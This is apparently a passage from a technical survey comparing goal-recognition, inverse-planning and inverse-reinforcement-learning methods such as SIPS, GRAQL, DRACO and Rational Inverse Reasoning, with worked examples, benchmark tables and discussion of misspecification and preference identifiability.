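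2. When a new observation arrives, move each particle one step along its plan. If its plan has run out, run the limited planner to extend it.
3. Multiply the particle's weight by the probability of the observation, given where the particle's plan has put the agent. The model allows for small errors of measurement, so a near miss keeps some weight.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, copy the heavy ones and drop the light ones before the next observation.
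5. Optionally, try to repair particles after this copying. The program proposes either a goal near the agent's present position, or a new plan from about the time the old one stopped matching the observations. It accepts or rejects the proposal by a standard probabilistic rule.

The probability of a goal is the share of total weight held by particles with that goal. The observer saves computation by planning only when a particle's plan runs out. Bayesian IRL must compute a policy for every goal before the agent moves, and the plan-recognition baseline must compute a new plan for every goal after each step.

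### A direct test across the three traditions

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL in their main results and with plan recognition in a supplement. The plan-recognition baseline scores a goal by exp(−β × excess cost). They used two versions of Bayesian IRL. One computes its policies by sampling states at random, and the other is given the states the test paths will visit, which a real observer couldn't know in advance.

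The table covers paths that aren't optimal. It gives the share of problems in which the true goal ranked first when the observer had seen half the path, followed by the average computing time per step.

| Domain (number of goals) | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL, paths known in advance | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi carrying a passenger (3) | 50%, 2.3 s | 42%, 0.16 s | 46%, 0.15 s | 100%, 7.7 s |
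| Maze with doors, keys and gems (3) | 75%, 0.87 s | 33%, 133 s | 55%, 6.3 s | 70%, 3.1 s |
| Spelling words with blocks (5) | 90%, 4.4 s | 47%, 61 s | 77%, 2.1 s | 100%, 39 s |
| Attacks on computer servers (20) | 80%, 27 s | 5%, 1,040 s | 100%, 5.6 s | 100%, 330 s |

SIPS does far better than ordinary Bayesian IRL in three of the four domains, but this is weak evidence that the softmax rule is a bad model of the agent. Most of these domains have so many states that Bayesian IRL never finished computing its policies, and it performed at or near chance. Bayesian IRL also rewarded the agent only on arrival, with a discount factor of 0.9, and an observer with that setting learned almost nothing from the first step on the grid. The running times aren't strictly comparable either, because the two methods ran on different machines and in different programming languages.

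The comparison with plan recognition is fairer, because both programs used the same machine and the same search code. Plan recognition was more accurate in three domains and took between 3 and 12 times as long per step. In the taxi domain, it always ranked the true goal first at the halfway point, but gave it an average probability of only 0.35, where chance is 0.33. In the maze, SIPS was slightly more accurate at the halfway point, but plan recognition led by 83% to 70% at the three-quarter point.

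This result is surprising because the researchers generated the paths with the same agent model that SIPS assumes. An observer with the right model and ten particles per goal did worse than one with a cruder model and a thorough planner. The paths and the small number of particles probably both contributed. In most of these domains the agent can undo its mistakes, so the true goal usually stays among the easiest to reach. SIPS also ran without its repair step in these tests, so once it had dropped every particle with the true goal, it couldn't recover that goal.

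Modelling the agent's planning is an advantage when the agent makes a mistake it cannot undo. In the maze, each key can open only one door. In one path, the agent wanted a blue gem, walked past two keys it needed, and used its only key on the first door in the way. SIPS already favoured the blue gem as the agent turned towards that door, and continued to favour it afterwards. Bayesian IRL ended up rating a red gem most likely. Plan recognition could no longer find a plan for any of the three gems, so it went back to rating them equally. In another failed path, plan recognition favoured one gem only because it was the one the agent could still obtain.

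Paths with backtracking gave a smaller difference. When the agent turned round to fetch a key it had missed, SIPS changed its inferred goal at once. Plan recognition took several steps to recover, because the wasted distance still counted against the true goal. The researchers also asked a few people (the paper says eight in one place and five in another) to judge ten paths, six of them clumsy or failed. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with Bayesian IRL. This suggests that people allow for poor planning in others, but there were too few people and paths to establish it.

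SIPS can still be useful when its model of the agent's planning is only roughly right. After seeing three quarters of each path from five human volunteers, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks. On the simulated agents it was built for, it scored 73% and 87%. It did worst, at 43%, on simulated agents that judged their progress only by counting unmet goal conditions. But an observer that correctly assumed this did no better (37%), so the main problem was that the agents behaved almost at random. Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether the observer's model is wrong or the agent's behavior reveals little about its goal.

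### Learning the habit from examples

Wednesday's walker is based on the main example in *GRAIL*, in which a person heading to either a grocery store or a workplace consistently takes the park route to the store.

The remedy is to replace the planner with examples. For each goal on the list, the program collects demonstrations by an agent pursuing that goal and trains a policy to imitate them. The researchers tried three ways of doing this:

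- Behavioural cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning: given the state, predict the action in the demonstrations.
- Generative adversarial imitation learning uses the same kind of contest between networks as adversarial IRL, but doesn't learn a reward function.
- Adversarial IRL does learn one, but the recogniser uses only the policy.

To recognise a goal, the program compares the agent's actions with those each goal's policy would have produced, and picks the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared error. The program doesn't need a planner at this stage. However, the error isn't a probability, so the observer can use it to rank the goals but not to judge how likely each one is.

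The researchers report results as F1 scores, which combine how often a guessed goal is right with how often the program finds each true goal, and have a maximum of 1. For the park example they used a nine-by-nine grid with two goals. The demonstrator always went north and then east to one goal, and east and then south to the other. After seeing 20% to 40% of a path, all three versions scored 1, while GRAQL, a recogniser that learns by trial and error how to reach each goal, scored between 0.3 and 0.5. This confirms that examples can supply what a model of optimal behaviour lacks. But the test was easy, because the demonstrator never varied its routes and its first move revealed the goal to anyone who had seen them before.

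In another test, the agent kept to the shortest path but turned needlessly on the spot before each action. The next table compares this behavior with clean paths on the same grid.

| Behaviour | Goals | Share of path seen | GRAQL | Behavioural cloning | Generative adversarial | Adversarial IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointless turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Pointless turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
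| Shortest paths | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Shortest paths | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The paper reports a gain of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 under suboptimal behaviour, which about matches the results with four or six goals. With two goals and only a tenth of the path, GRAQL scored higher on both kinds of behaviour. Scores also varied considerably between runs. For six goals with pointless turns, the standard deviation was 0.26 for GRAQL and 0.17 for behavioural cloning. In a third test, a simulated robot arm reached for one of four targets with random noise added to its movements, and the program received the first 2% of each movement. The gain over DRACO, a recogniser designed for continuous movement, was up to 0.4.

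These are small simulated worlds with at most six goals, and the researchers programmed the habits themselves. The larger restriction is that every goal needs its own demonstrations, seven per goal on the grid and 150 for the robot arm. If the walker starts visiting a new dentist, the program has no policy for that goal, even if she goes through the same park. An observer who had inferred that she likes parks could predict the route. IRL is meant to allow this kind of transfer, but the observer has to decide that she values the park and doesn't just walk through it out of habit.

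### Which wrong assumptions IRL survives

If an IRL observer's model of the agent's behaviour is wrong, the rewards it infers can be wrong too. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the model are harmless, assuming the observer has unlimited data. They use two standards. The lenient one requires only that the inferred reward function have the same optimal policies as the true one, while the strict one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

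| The observer assumes | Errors it can afford by the lenient standard | Errors it can afford by the strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal agent | None | None; even a correct model falls short |
| The softmax rule | Any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong value for the parameter that sets how random the agent is |

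A wrong β is harmless because the softmax rule depends only on the product of β and the action values. An observer that assumes half the true β infers rewards twice as large, and the doubled rewards rank the policies in the same order.

An agent that makes large mistakes as often as small ones illustrates the gap between the two standards. Suppose it has three options worth 10, 9 and 0, and takes the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A softmax observer with β = 1 infers that both of the others are worth 2.9 less than the best. The observer correctly identifies the agent's favourite, but if that option becomes unavailable, it can't tell the option worth 9 from the one worth 0.

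Slips and habits also differ under the lenient standard. An agent that slips now and then still takes the best action most often, so the observer can recover the best policy even with the wrong formula for the slips. But a wasteful habit, such as always looking at the river first, can make a worse action the most frequent one, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the lenient standard. For example, suppose tea is in the next room and coffee is one room further on. The woman in the building values tea at 6 and coffee at 10, but she is impatient. Her discount factor is 0.5, so the coffee counts for only 5, and by the softmax rule with β = 1 she takes the tea 73% of the time. The observer knows that tea is worth 6 to her but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, so it mistakes her impatience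 for a preference for tea and concludes that coffee is worth about 5.6. When somebody moves the coffee next to the tea, the observer expects her to choose tea more often than not, but she chooses coffee 98% of the time.

Skalse and Abate find this fragility surprising, because researchers usually choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily, and it is often hard to tell afterwards which one an agent used. They add that the theorem requires the best policies to match exactly. A nearly correct discount factor will presumably give nearly correct policies. Knowing more about the reward can also help. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best.

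A yes-or-no standard can't measure how close an inferred reward function is to the correct one, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance between reward functions. It ignores changes that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, and rescales what is left to a standard size. The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike and can be at most 1. Subtracting one table of rewards from another would not work, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing the ranking, and two tables of tiny rewards can be almost equal yet rank the policies in opposite orders.

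Using this measure, they conclude that very small errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, suppose a woman slightly prefers the right-hand of two rooms and, by the softmax rule, would choose the left one 49.5% of the time. She also has a faint tendency to drift left, which raises this to 50.5%. An observer that doesn't know about the drift infers that she prefers the left-hand room. The model was wrong by one percentage point, yet the inferred and true reward functions are as far apart as they can be. This is an extreme case, since her choices would give little evidence of her preference even without the drift, but no model of human behaviour is accurate to the last percentage point.

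The observer can also be wrong about which options the agent had. If it doesn't know that the coffee room was locked, it will take the agent's visit to the tea room as evidence that the agent prefers tea. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work in which such errors were sometimes catastrophic.

### When the observer must infer the planning as well

An observer without a reliable model of how an agent plans might try to infer that model from behaviour, along with the agent's reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't determine the model, even when the observer knows the agent's entire policy and how its environment works. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes any biases. A planner and a reward function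 are compatible with the behaviour if together they produce the agent's policy.

Any reward function at all passes this test. Take the agent in the three rooms that always goes to C and stays there. All of these explanations fit it perfectly:

- It likes being in C and plans well.
- It dislikes being in C and plans as badly as possible.
- It wants nothing, and its planner outputs "go to C and stay" whatever the reward function is.
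- It gets a reward for each action it in fact takes, and never looks beyond the next action.

In the last section, an observer could separate the place reward from the route reward by watching the agent under another discount factor or in another building. That doesn't help here, because in every building the agent that dislikes C and plans perversely acts the same as the agent that likes C and plans well.

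Most people would reject the last three explanations as contrived, and a natural way to make this precise is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. A program for the planner and the reward function can also produce the policy, by applying one to the other. The policy therefore takes hardly any more code than the simplest explanation that fits it.
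2. Given the policy, a few extra lines are enough to write a planner that ignores its input, or a reward function that pays 1 for whatever the policy does.
3. These contrived explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. Reversing an explanation, so that the agent wants the opposite and plans perversely, takes only two minus signs. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes what someone wants from what she most wants to avoid.

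The paper argues and conjectures that the explanation we would accept is more complex than the contrived ones, but does not prove it. An acceptable account of a person has to include her biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account has to include the strength of the effect for each good. It must also specify which of her choices are mistakes, and people disagree about that between cultures, within a culture, and even with themselves when the question is worded differently. The policy contains none of this information, so the description has to be longer.

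The argument also depends on the programming language, because somebody could invent one in which the true explanation is a single character. The paper assumes a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as putting a minus sign in front of a function are short. It also considers other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, since the contrived programs run about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would rule out the pairs above, but one could still divide the states into two groups and use a different contrived explanation in each.

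All these explanations predict the same behaviour, so an observer who only wants to know what the agent will do next can use any of them. The choice matters to a helper, who would lock the agent out of C if they believed it disliked C. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that no cautious policy avoids this problem, because whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

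People still regularly work out what others want, and they often agree with one another. To do this, they must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about what people tend to want and what counts as a sensible way to pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

### Assumptions from outside the behaviour

One reply is to allow only a few kinds of planner, each with a handful of unknown settings. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman took this approach. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they used Bayesian inference to identify particular biases together with the agent's preferences. Their biases included short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which a short delay lowers the value of a reward steeply and further delay lowers it much less. (Someone with this bias may plan to skip the cake and then change her mind at the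 café door.)

With a restriction of this kind, an observer can work out both how impatient the tea drinker is and how much she likes coffee. Suppose the observer is sure that she follows the softmax rule with β = 1 and that tea is worth 6 to her, but doesn't know her discount factor or what coffee is worth. When both drinks are next door, she takes coffee 98% of the time, so coffee must be worth 4 more than tea, or 10. When the coffee is one room further on, she takes tea 73% of the time, so the coffee must then count for 1 less than tea, or 5. Her discount factor is therefore 0.5. Two situations are enough to find both unknowns only because the observer has ruled out perverse planners and assumed that she is equally patient in both places. If her actual bias isn't in the family of biases the observer considers, the observer will still find the best-fitting settings but may be wrong about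 her tastes.

SIPS applies the same reply to goals instead of rewards. Its family contains agents that search for a limited time, guided by a rough estimate of the distance to the goal. This estimate lets a distant gem attract the agent, whereas short-sighted agents in earlier models ignored anything beyond a fixed number of steps. The results on human volunteers are evidence that such a family can resemble real people closely enough for the method to identify a goal from a short list. They don't show that the resemblance is close enough for the harder task of recovering a reward function.

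The other reply is to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate list work by Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) as an example. The observer first learns the planner by watching the agent in tasks whose rewards the observer already knows. It then holds the planner fixed and infers the rewards in new tasks. If the observer has no such tasks, it can start with a flexible, roughly softmax-rational planner and adapt it to the behaviour, assuming that the agent's real planner is not too far from this starting point. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system of this kind, then under anonymous review, as "a promising first try". The starting point matters because it is far from the perverse planners that would fit the behaviour equally well.

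*GRAIL* recently tested the version with known tasks, again to infer goals. Each demonstration is labeled with the agent's goal, so the program can learn how the agent pursues that goal, including its habits. It does well on new paths to the same goals, but it has not been tested on the harder problem of applying a learned habit to a goal without demonstrations. An observer would need to do this to learn a bias in one task and use it to infer rewards in another.

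Learning from known tasks also requires the assumed reward in those tasks to be correct. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a strong hand, has to call or fold, and calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is stronger. These opposite aims lead to the same call. An observer who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner, provided it could tell which of her thoughts were about which. An observer who assumed she wanted to win money, and used the game to learn how she plans, would draw the wrong conclusion if she was hoping to lose.

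## Where candidate goals come from and what the inference costs

An observer at Alice's poker table can judge whether she wants to win money or flatter Bob only if both goals are among its candidates. Each method gets its candidate goals from a different source, and someone has to supply them.

*Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) notes that recognisers with a plan library are fast and accurate, but that writing the library takes a lot of time and knowledge. Recognisers that use a planning domain instead need only a description of the actions and a list of goals. Inverse planning needs a similar list plus a prior probability for each goal. IRL replaces the list with a space of reward functions, usually defined by weights on features, and somebody has to choose the features. Such a space quickly becomes too large to list. Twenty features that the agent either likes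 or ignores give about a million reward functions.

### Twenty goals and ten steps

Suppose a map has 10,000 locations, four moves from each, and 20 possible destinations. An observer watches somebody take ten steps and updates its estimate of the destination after each one. If the method uses a plan library, the library has five routes to each destination. The maximum entropy IRL program first learns people's shared preferences from recorded trips to the same 20 destinations, adjusting its weights 100 times.

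| Method | Before the walk | After each step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan library | Somebody writes 100 routes | 100 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |
| Cost difference, Ramírez and Geffner | Nothing | 40 planner calls | 400 planner calls |
| Simpler difference, Masters and Sardina | 20 planner calls | 20 planner calls | 220 planner calls |
| Inverse planning with the softmax rule | 20 MDPs to solve | 20 multiplications | 20 MDPs and 200 multiplications |
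| Maximum entropy IRL, then prediction | 2,000 backward passes | 20 look-ups | 2,000 passes and 200 look-ups |

The units in the table represent very different amounts of computation. Comparing a few actions with a stored route takes almost no time. A planner call takes longer, though the planner usually searches only part of the map. Solving an MDP computes a value for every move from every location. That is 40,000 values per destination and 800,000 in all, mostly for places the walker never visits. This is manageable for a map, but each yes-or-no fact added to a planning domain can double the number of states. Because of this growth, Bayesian IRL often failed to finish computing its policies in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' tests.

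The IRL program needs 2,000 passes because each time it adjusts the weights, the cost of every road changes and it must recompute the best routes to all 20 destinations. Once it has learned the weights, adding a destination takes one more pass and no new demonstrations.

The counts also apply only if the walker has one destination. If she might have two, the 20 destinations give another 190 pairs, so the cost-difference method needs 420 planner calls per step instead of 40.

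Inverse planning can work without solving the whole MDP. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) considers an observer who sees only a snapshot of an agent and has to infer where it came from and where it is going. An earlier method simulated complete journeys and discarded those that missed the agent's position, which took over 300,000 simulated journeys per candidate goal on a 7-by-7 grid. Chandra and colleagues instead start from the observed position and trace possible journeys backwards to a start and forwards to the goal, so every journey passes through that position. They got comparable results with 10 journeys per goal. They also replace the full MDP solution with a search that runs backwards from the goal and reuses the distances it has already found, so the program doesn't plan for places the inference never uses.

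### Facts that no plan can avoid

Another way to save time is to recognize goals without any planning during recognition, by using landmarks. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. If the only coffee machine is in room K and the only door to K opens off the corridor, anyone outside K who wants coffee must be in the corridor at some point.

Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, find landmarks with an existing algorithm from planning research:

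1. It starts from a fact in the goal and looks at all the actions that could make it true. If they share a precondition, that precondition is a possible landmark, and the program works further back from there.
2. To check a possible landmark, it removes every action that would achieve it and asks whether the agent could still reach the goal. To make this fast, it ignores the facts that actions make false, which can only make the goal easier to reach. If the goal is still out of reach, the landmark is genuine.

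Finding every landmark is as hard as planning, so the program looks only for those it can find quickly, once for each goal. As observations come in, it counts how many of each goal's landmarks the agent has achieved. When the agent achieves a landmark, the program also counts any that must have come before it, so missing observations have little effect.

In one example, a robot arm arranges lettered blocks to spell "red", "bed" or "sad". The observer sees the arm take E off A and later put it on D. By then the arm has achieved 6 of 10 landmarks for "red" (60%), 5 of 10 for "bed" (50%) and 5 of 11 for "sad" (45%). The observer keeps every goal whose percentage is within a chosen margin of the highest. With a margin of zero, only "red" remains, while a margin of 10 percentage points also keeps "bed".

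But putting E on D helps with "red" and "bed" equally. "Red" is ahead because R was already free on the table, whereas B started under D. The lead therefore reflects the blocks' starting arrangement, not the arm's actions. Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited*, found that recognition improves when landmarks that are true at the start are not counted.

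With 20 goals, ten observations and ten landmarks per goal, the program makes about 2,000 simple checks, while the cost-difference method makes 400 planner calls. Pereira and Meneguzzi (2016) reported in *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* that their landmark method was ten times as fast as the best existing recogniser, and more accurate. They also used landmarks as a filter in front of a planner. If the filter cuts 20 goals to 4, the planner solves 8 problems per step instead of 40, but it can't recover a goal the filter wrongly removed.

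How well landmark counting works depends on the environment. On the open grid with goals L, M and R, an agent can walk round any cell, so the only landmarks are the start and the goal itself. The agent must enter one of the cells next to its goal, but Pereira and colleagues' recogniser doesn't use landmarks that can be met in more than one way. It would therefore rate the three goals equally until the agent arrived. Counting landmarks also ignores plan cost, so an agent that goes a long way round scores as well as one that takes the shortest route. This helps when the agent is clumsy, but it discards the evidence that cost-based methods rely on.

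### Learning a policy for each goal in advance

GRAQL, one of the baselines in the last section, does its heavy computation before observation begins. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) introduced it for settings where nobody has written a planning domain but a program can practise in the environment.

For each goal on the list, GRAQL gives a reward of 100 for reaching it and 0 for everything else, with a discount factor of 0.9. The program makes 500 attempts, choosing actions mostly at random at first and less so later, and fills in a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. Amado and colleagues found that 30,000 attempts gave plans of much the same length as 500, because the result depended on whether the program had reached the goal at least once.

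To recognise a goal, the program compares the observed actions with each goal's table. Amado and colleagues tried three scores:

- Summed value adds up the table entries for the observed actions.
- Policy comparison turns each table into a policy, by dividing an action's value by the total for all actions in that state, and measures how far the observed actions depart from it.
- Divergence point looks for the first observed action whose probability under that policy is 0.1 or less. The later this happens, the better the goal fits.

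In the corridor with two doors, a fully learned table for the kitchen would give the left door a value of 81 and the right door 65.6. For the library, both would be 72.9. If the walker takes the left door, summed value correctly ranks the kitchen first. But it also favours goals just because they are close. Suppose a cupboard is one step through the right-hand door. A walker who takes the left door could still turn back and reach the cupboard in three steps in total, so the cupboard also gets 81, even though she has just walked away from it.

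The policies also favor the best move much less strongly than the softmax rule does. A walker who wants the kitchen takes the left door with probability 0.55, compared with 0.88 under the softmax rule with β = 1. On the open grid, even a wasted move would have a probability above 0.2, so with fully learned tables there would be no divergence point.

Amado and colleagues tested GRAQL on 30 problems with four similar goals each, in seven versions with different gaps and errors in the record. The errors are two wrong moves followed by two moves to undo them. The next table gives the F-scores, which are the same measure as the F1 scores for *GRAIL*.

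| Domain | Record | Policy comparison | Summed value | Ramírez and Geffner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 10% of steps | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Blocks | Complete | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Blocks | 50%, with errors | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 10% of steps | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Complete | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 50%, with errors | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
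| Grid | 10% of steps | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Grid | Complete | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Grid | 50%, with errors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Ramírez and Geffner's method loses points mostly because several goals tie for first place. Given a tenth of the steps in the blocks domain, it included the true goal 90% of the time, but only a quarter of the goals it returned were right (a precision of 0.25), about the same as if it had returned all four candidates. A tenth of these short plans is about one step, so a tie may be the right answer.

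GRAQL also had more information, because it received the state of the world at each observed step, while the planning method used only the actions. When Amado and colleagues withheld the states, summed value still had the higher F-score in the blocks and Hanoi domains. On the grid, however, its precision fell to 0.23, slightly worse than picking one of the four goals at random. An action such as "go north" reveals little about the goal on a grid unless the observer knows where the agent was.

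*Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) extends the idea to images and continuous movement. Its method, DRACO, replaces each table with two neural networks: a policy that chooses actions and a second network that estimates how good a state is. DRACO trains the networks in a simulator, with a penalty that grows with the distance from the goal. One of its scores is the average difference between the observed actions and those the policy would have taken. Another divides the difference by the spread of the policy's actions. If the policy for a goal moves the arm 2 cm to the left on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, an observed movement of 3 cm to the left is two standard deviations away. DRACO then converts the averages into a probability for each goal.

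Nageris and colleagues tested DRACO on small grids and on a simulated robot arm reaching for one of two to four targets. On the grids, every method scored perfectly with at least half the record. With a tenth of the record on a grid with lava to avoid, Ramírez and Geffner's method had an F-score of 0.87, against 0.60 for DRACO and 0.56 for GRAQL. This result is in the paper's own table, but it is an exception to the paper's claim that DRACO dominates the other two methods when less than half the record is available. On the robot arm, DRACO did clearly better than GRAQL, which has to divide the continuous space into small cells.

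They also cite as a strength that DRACO's leading goal is usually far ahead of the next. This is a weak argument, because DRACO averages the differences instead of adding them up. A hundred observed steps that each fit a goal slightly better than its rivals give that goal the same probability as one such step, whereas under Bayes' rule the evidence would accumulate.

| Method | Training | Storage | Time to recognise a goal |
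|---|---|---|---|
| DRACO | 13.5 minutes | 8 MB | 0.12 s |
| GRAQL | 1,108 minutes | 3,190 MB | 0.1 s |
| Ramírez and Geffner | None | – | 2 s |

DRACO trained on a GPU and GRAQL on a CPU, which accounts for part of the gap in training time. Even if DRACO's 13.5 minutes of training covers all the goals in a problem, it has to recognise about 430 goals to save as much time as the training took. GRAQL would have to recognise about 35,000. The training may still be worthwhile for an observer that has to answer while a person is reaching for a cup.

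Like plan recognition, both systems start with a list of goals. They compare the agent's actions with a policy for each goal, as inverse planning does, and they learn those policies by reinforcement learning. Neither system infers a reward function, because the programmer has already written one for each goal. Amado and colleagues argue that a goal recogniser doesn't need the agent's actual rewards. That is reasonable when the agent takes an ordinary route to a listed goal, but the last section's example of the walker who liked the park shows why it isn't always true.

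A learned score is also limited by its training. GRAQL's table has no useful information about states the program never reached, while DRACO's networks can extrapolate from similar states. Neither was trained on the walker's habits, which *GRAIL* learns from demonstrations. Nageris and colleagues point out that the policies needn't match the agent closely, as long as the policy for its true goal resembles its behaviour more than the other policies do.

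### New goals, and several agents at once

If a new café opens in the building, GRAQL and DRACO must train another policy before they can recognise a walk to it. Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2025), in *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments*, address this by dividing the work into three phases. The program first learns how the environment works, then adapts to a given set of goals, and finally interprets behaviour. When the goals change, it repeats the last two phases.

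Of the six recognisers in the software, GRAQL and DRACO are the two that can't practically adapt to new goals. GC-DRACO, a version of DRACO, can because it is goal-conditioned, meaning that a single network takes the goal as an input. The network can produce a policy for a goal it wasn't trained on, at least if that goal resembles its training goals. The benchmark tests this by giving each recogniser three to nine goals that were not in its training.

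Goal-conditioned policies are even more useful when there are several agents, because the number of candidates grows quickly. In *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026) consider four agents in two teams of two. The observer doesn't know who is working with whom or what each team is building. There are six ways to assign the agents to the two teams. Each team is stacking two, three or four of its seven blocks in some order, which gives 42 + 210 + 840 = 1,092 possible goals per team, so there are 6 × 1,092 × 1,092 = 7,154,784 complete explanations.

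The MAGR-BB system uses one network for all teams and goals. Given a team and a goal, the network gives the probability of each action, and the system sums the log probabilities of the observed actions. This is the likelihood calculation from inverse planning, with a learned policy in place of a solved MDP.

The program does less work because it scores each team separately. For each of the six assignments, it needs 1,092 scores per team, or 13,104 in total across all six. A complete explanation's score is the sum of one score from each team. The best explanation for an assignment therefore combines the best goal for each team, and the program can build the top few explanations in order without building the rest. It can also skip an assignment whose best possible total is below that of the tenth-best explanation found so far. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, which are never positive,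 so a total never rises as more steps come in, and an upper limit computed earlier remains valid.

At the last step, the program built 10 complete explanations instead of 7.15 million. But it ran only 2.4 to 2.9 times as fast as an exhaustive search, because most of the remaining work was scoring the teams, and skipping assignments reduced that work by at most about half.

MAGR-BB identified the right teams and goals in every test, but there were only five recorded trajectories at each of four noise levels. The teams also worked in separate areas with their own blocks, so they never got in each other's way. The program identified the teams after 1.6 steps on average, but when there was no noise it needed 6.4 of about 7 steps to get both goals right, by which time the towers were nearly finished.

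### Goals that nobody has listed

Thomas and colleagues could list every possible tower, but a household robot has no list of everything its owner might want. Someone who shows a robot how to put away a spatula and a brush may mean "put these two things in the pot", "put all the utensils in the pot", or "put the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size".

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, represent each of these as a short Python program. The program takes a description of a scene and returns goals, an order for them, and constraints such as keeping something upright. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, writes the candidates. The system then works as follows:

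1. The model looks at one to three demonstrations and proposes several programs.
2. The system checks whether the demonstration satisfies each program, and discards the program if it doesn't.
3. A planner generates other ways the person could have done what the program describes, and the system scores how sensible the demonstrated way was by comparison.
4. The model receives the scores and a report of what went wrong, and proposes improved programs. Good ones stay in the pool.
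5. After a fixed number of rounds, the system picks the program with the highest score. In a new room, it runs the program on the new scene and plans from scratch.

The comparison in step 3 uses the softmax rule twice, once for the choice of plan and once for how the person carries it out. It also favours plans with many low-cost ways to succeed over plans with only one, whereas Ramírez and Geffner's formula considers only the best way. As with the woman and the letterbox, a detour counts as evidence of a subgoal only if the person could have done everything else more directly.

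The system also has to prefer programs that are specific enough. If somebody puts a mug upright on a coaster, "put the mug down" and "put the mug on the coaster and keep it upright" both fit. Suppose one in ten easy ways of putting the mug down lands it on the coaster, and one in twenty of those keeps it upright throughout. The demonstration is then 200 times as probable under the specific program. The system estimates these fractions by adding one requirement at a time and counting how many simulated movements still qualify.

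Zandonati and colleagues tested this on 35 tasks in which an agent slides shapes around a table. Twenty-five tasks were mainly spatial, such as moving all the red objects to a corner, and ten also involved conditions or counting. In the comparison system, the same kind of model wrote and revised programs without the planner's scores. The table shows how often the chosen program produced the right result in new scenes.

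| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| With conditions or counting | 3 | 24% | 14% |

Two extra demonstrations nearly doubled the success rate on spatial tasks when a planner tested the candidate programs against them, but barely helped without a planner. People also made mistakes on these tasks. The system matched their rate of correct explanations when allowed five guesses and exceeded it with ten, so the right program was often among its candidates but not ranked first.

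In tests with a real robot arm on four long tidying tasks, the system found the right program for three tasks, whether it had one demonstration or three. The resulting plans succeeded in new scenes 42% of the time with one demonstration and 57% with three. Without the planner's scores, the success rate with three demonstrations fell to 10%, and the system never found a program equivalent to the right one. These figures count correct plans and don't include the times the robot dropped something. Four tasks are also too few to show how the method would do in an ordinary kitchen.

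The method's central idea, scoring an explanation by how rational it makes the behaviour, comes from inverse planning. The planner and the explicit goals come from the same field as planning-based goal recognition, and the demonstrations are the kind of data IRL uses, but the proposals come from none of the three traditions.

*AutoToM* (2025) addresses the corresponding problem for beliefs and desires. It has no fixed list of possible mental states, and it must also decide which kinds to consider. Explaining why the woman looked into room K and left again requires a model with beliefs, while a goal may be enough to explain why somebody took the shorter of two corridors. *AutoToM* proposes a model, uses it to answer the question by Bayesian inverse planning, and revises it based on the result. It also selects the relevant moments in the story. Baker and colleagues made all of these choices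 by hand in their models.

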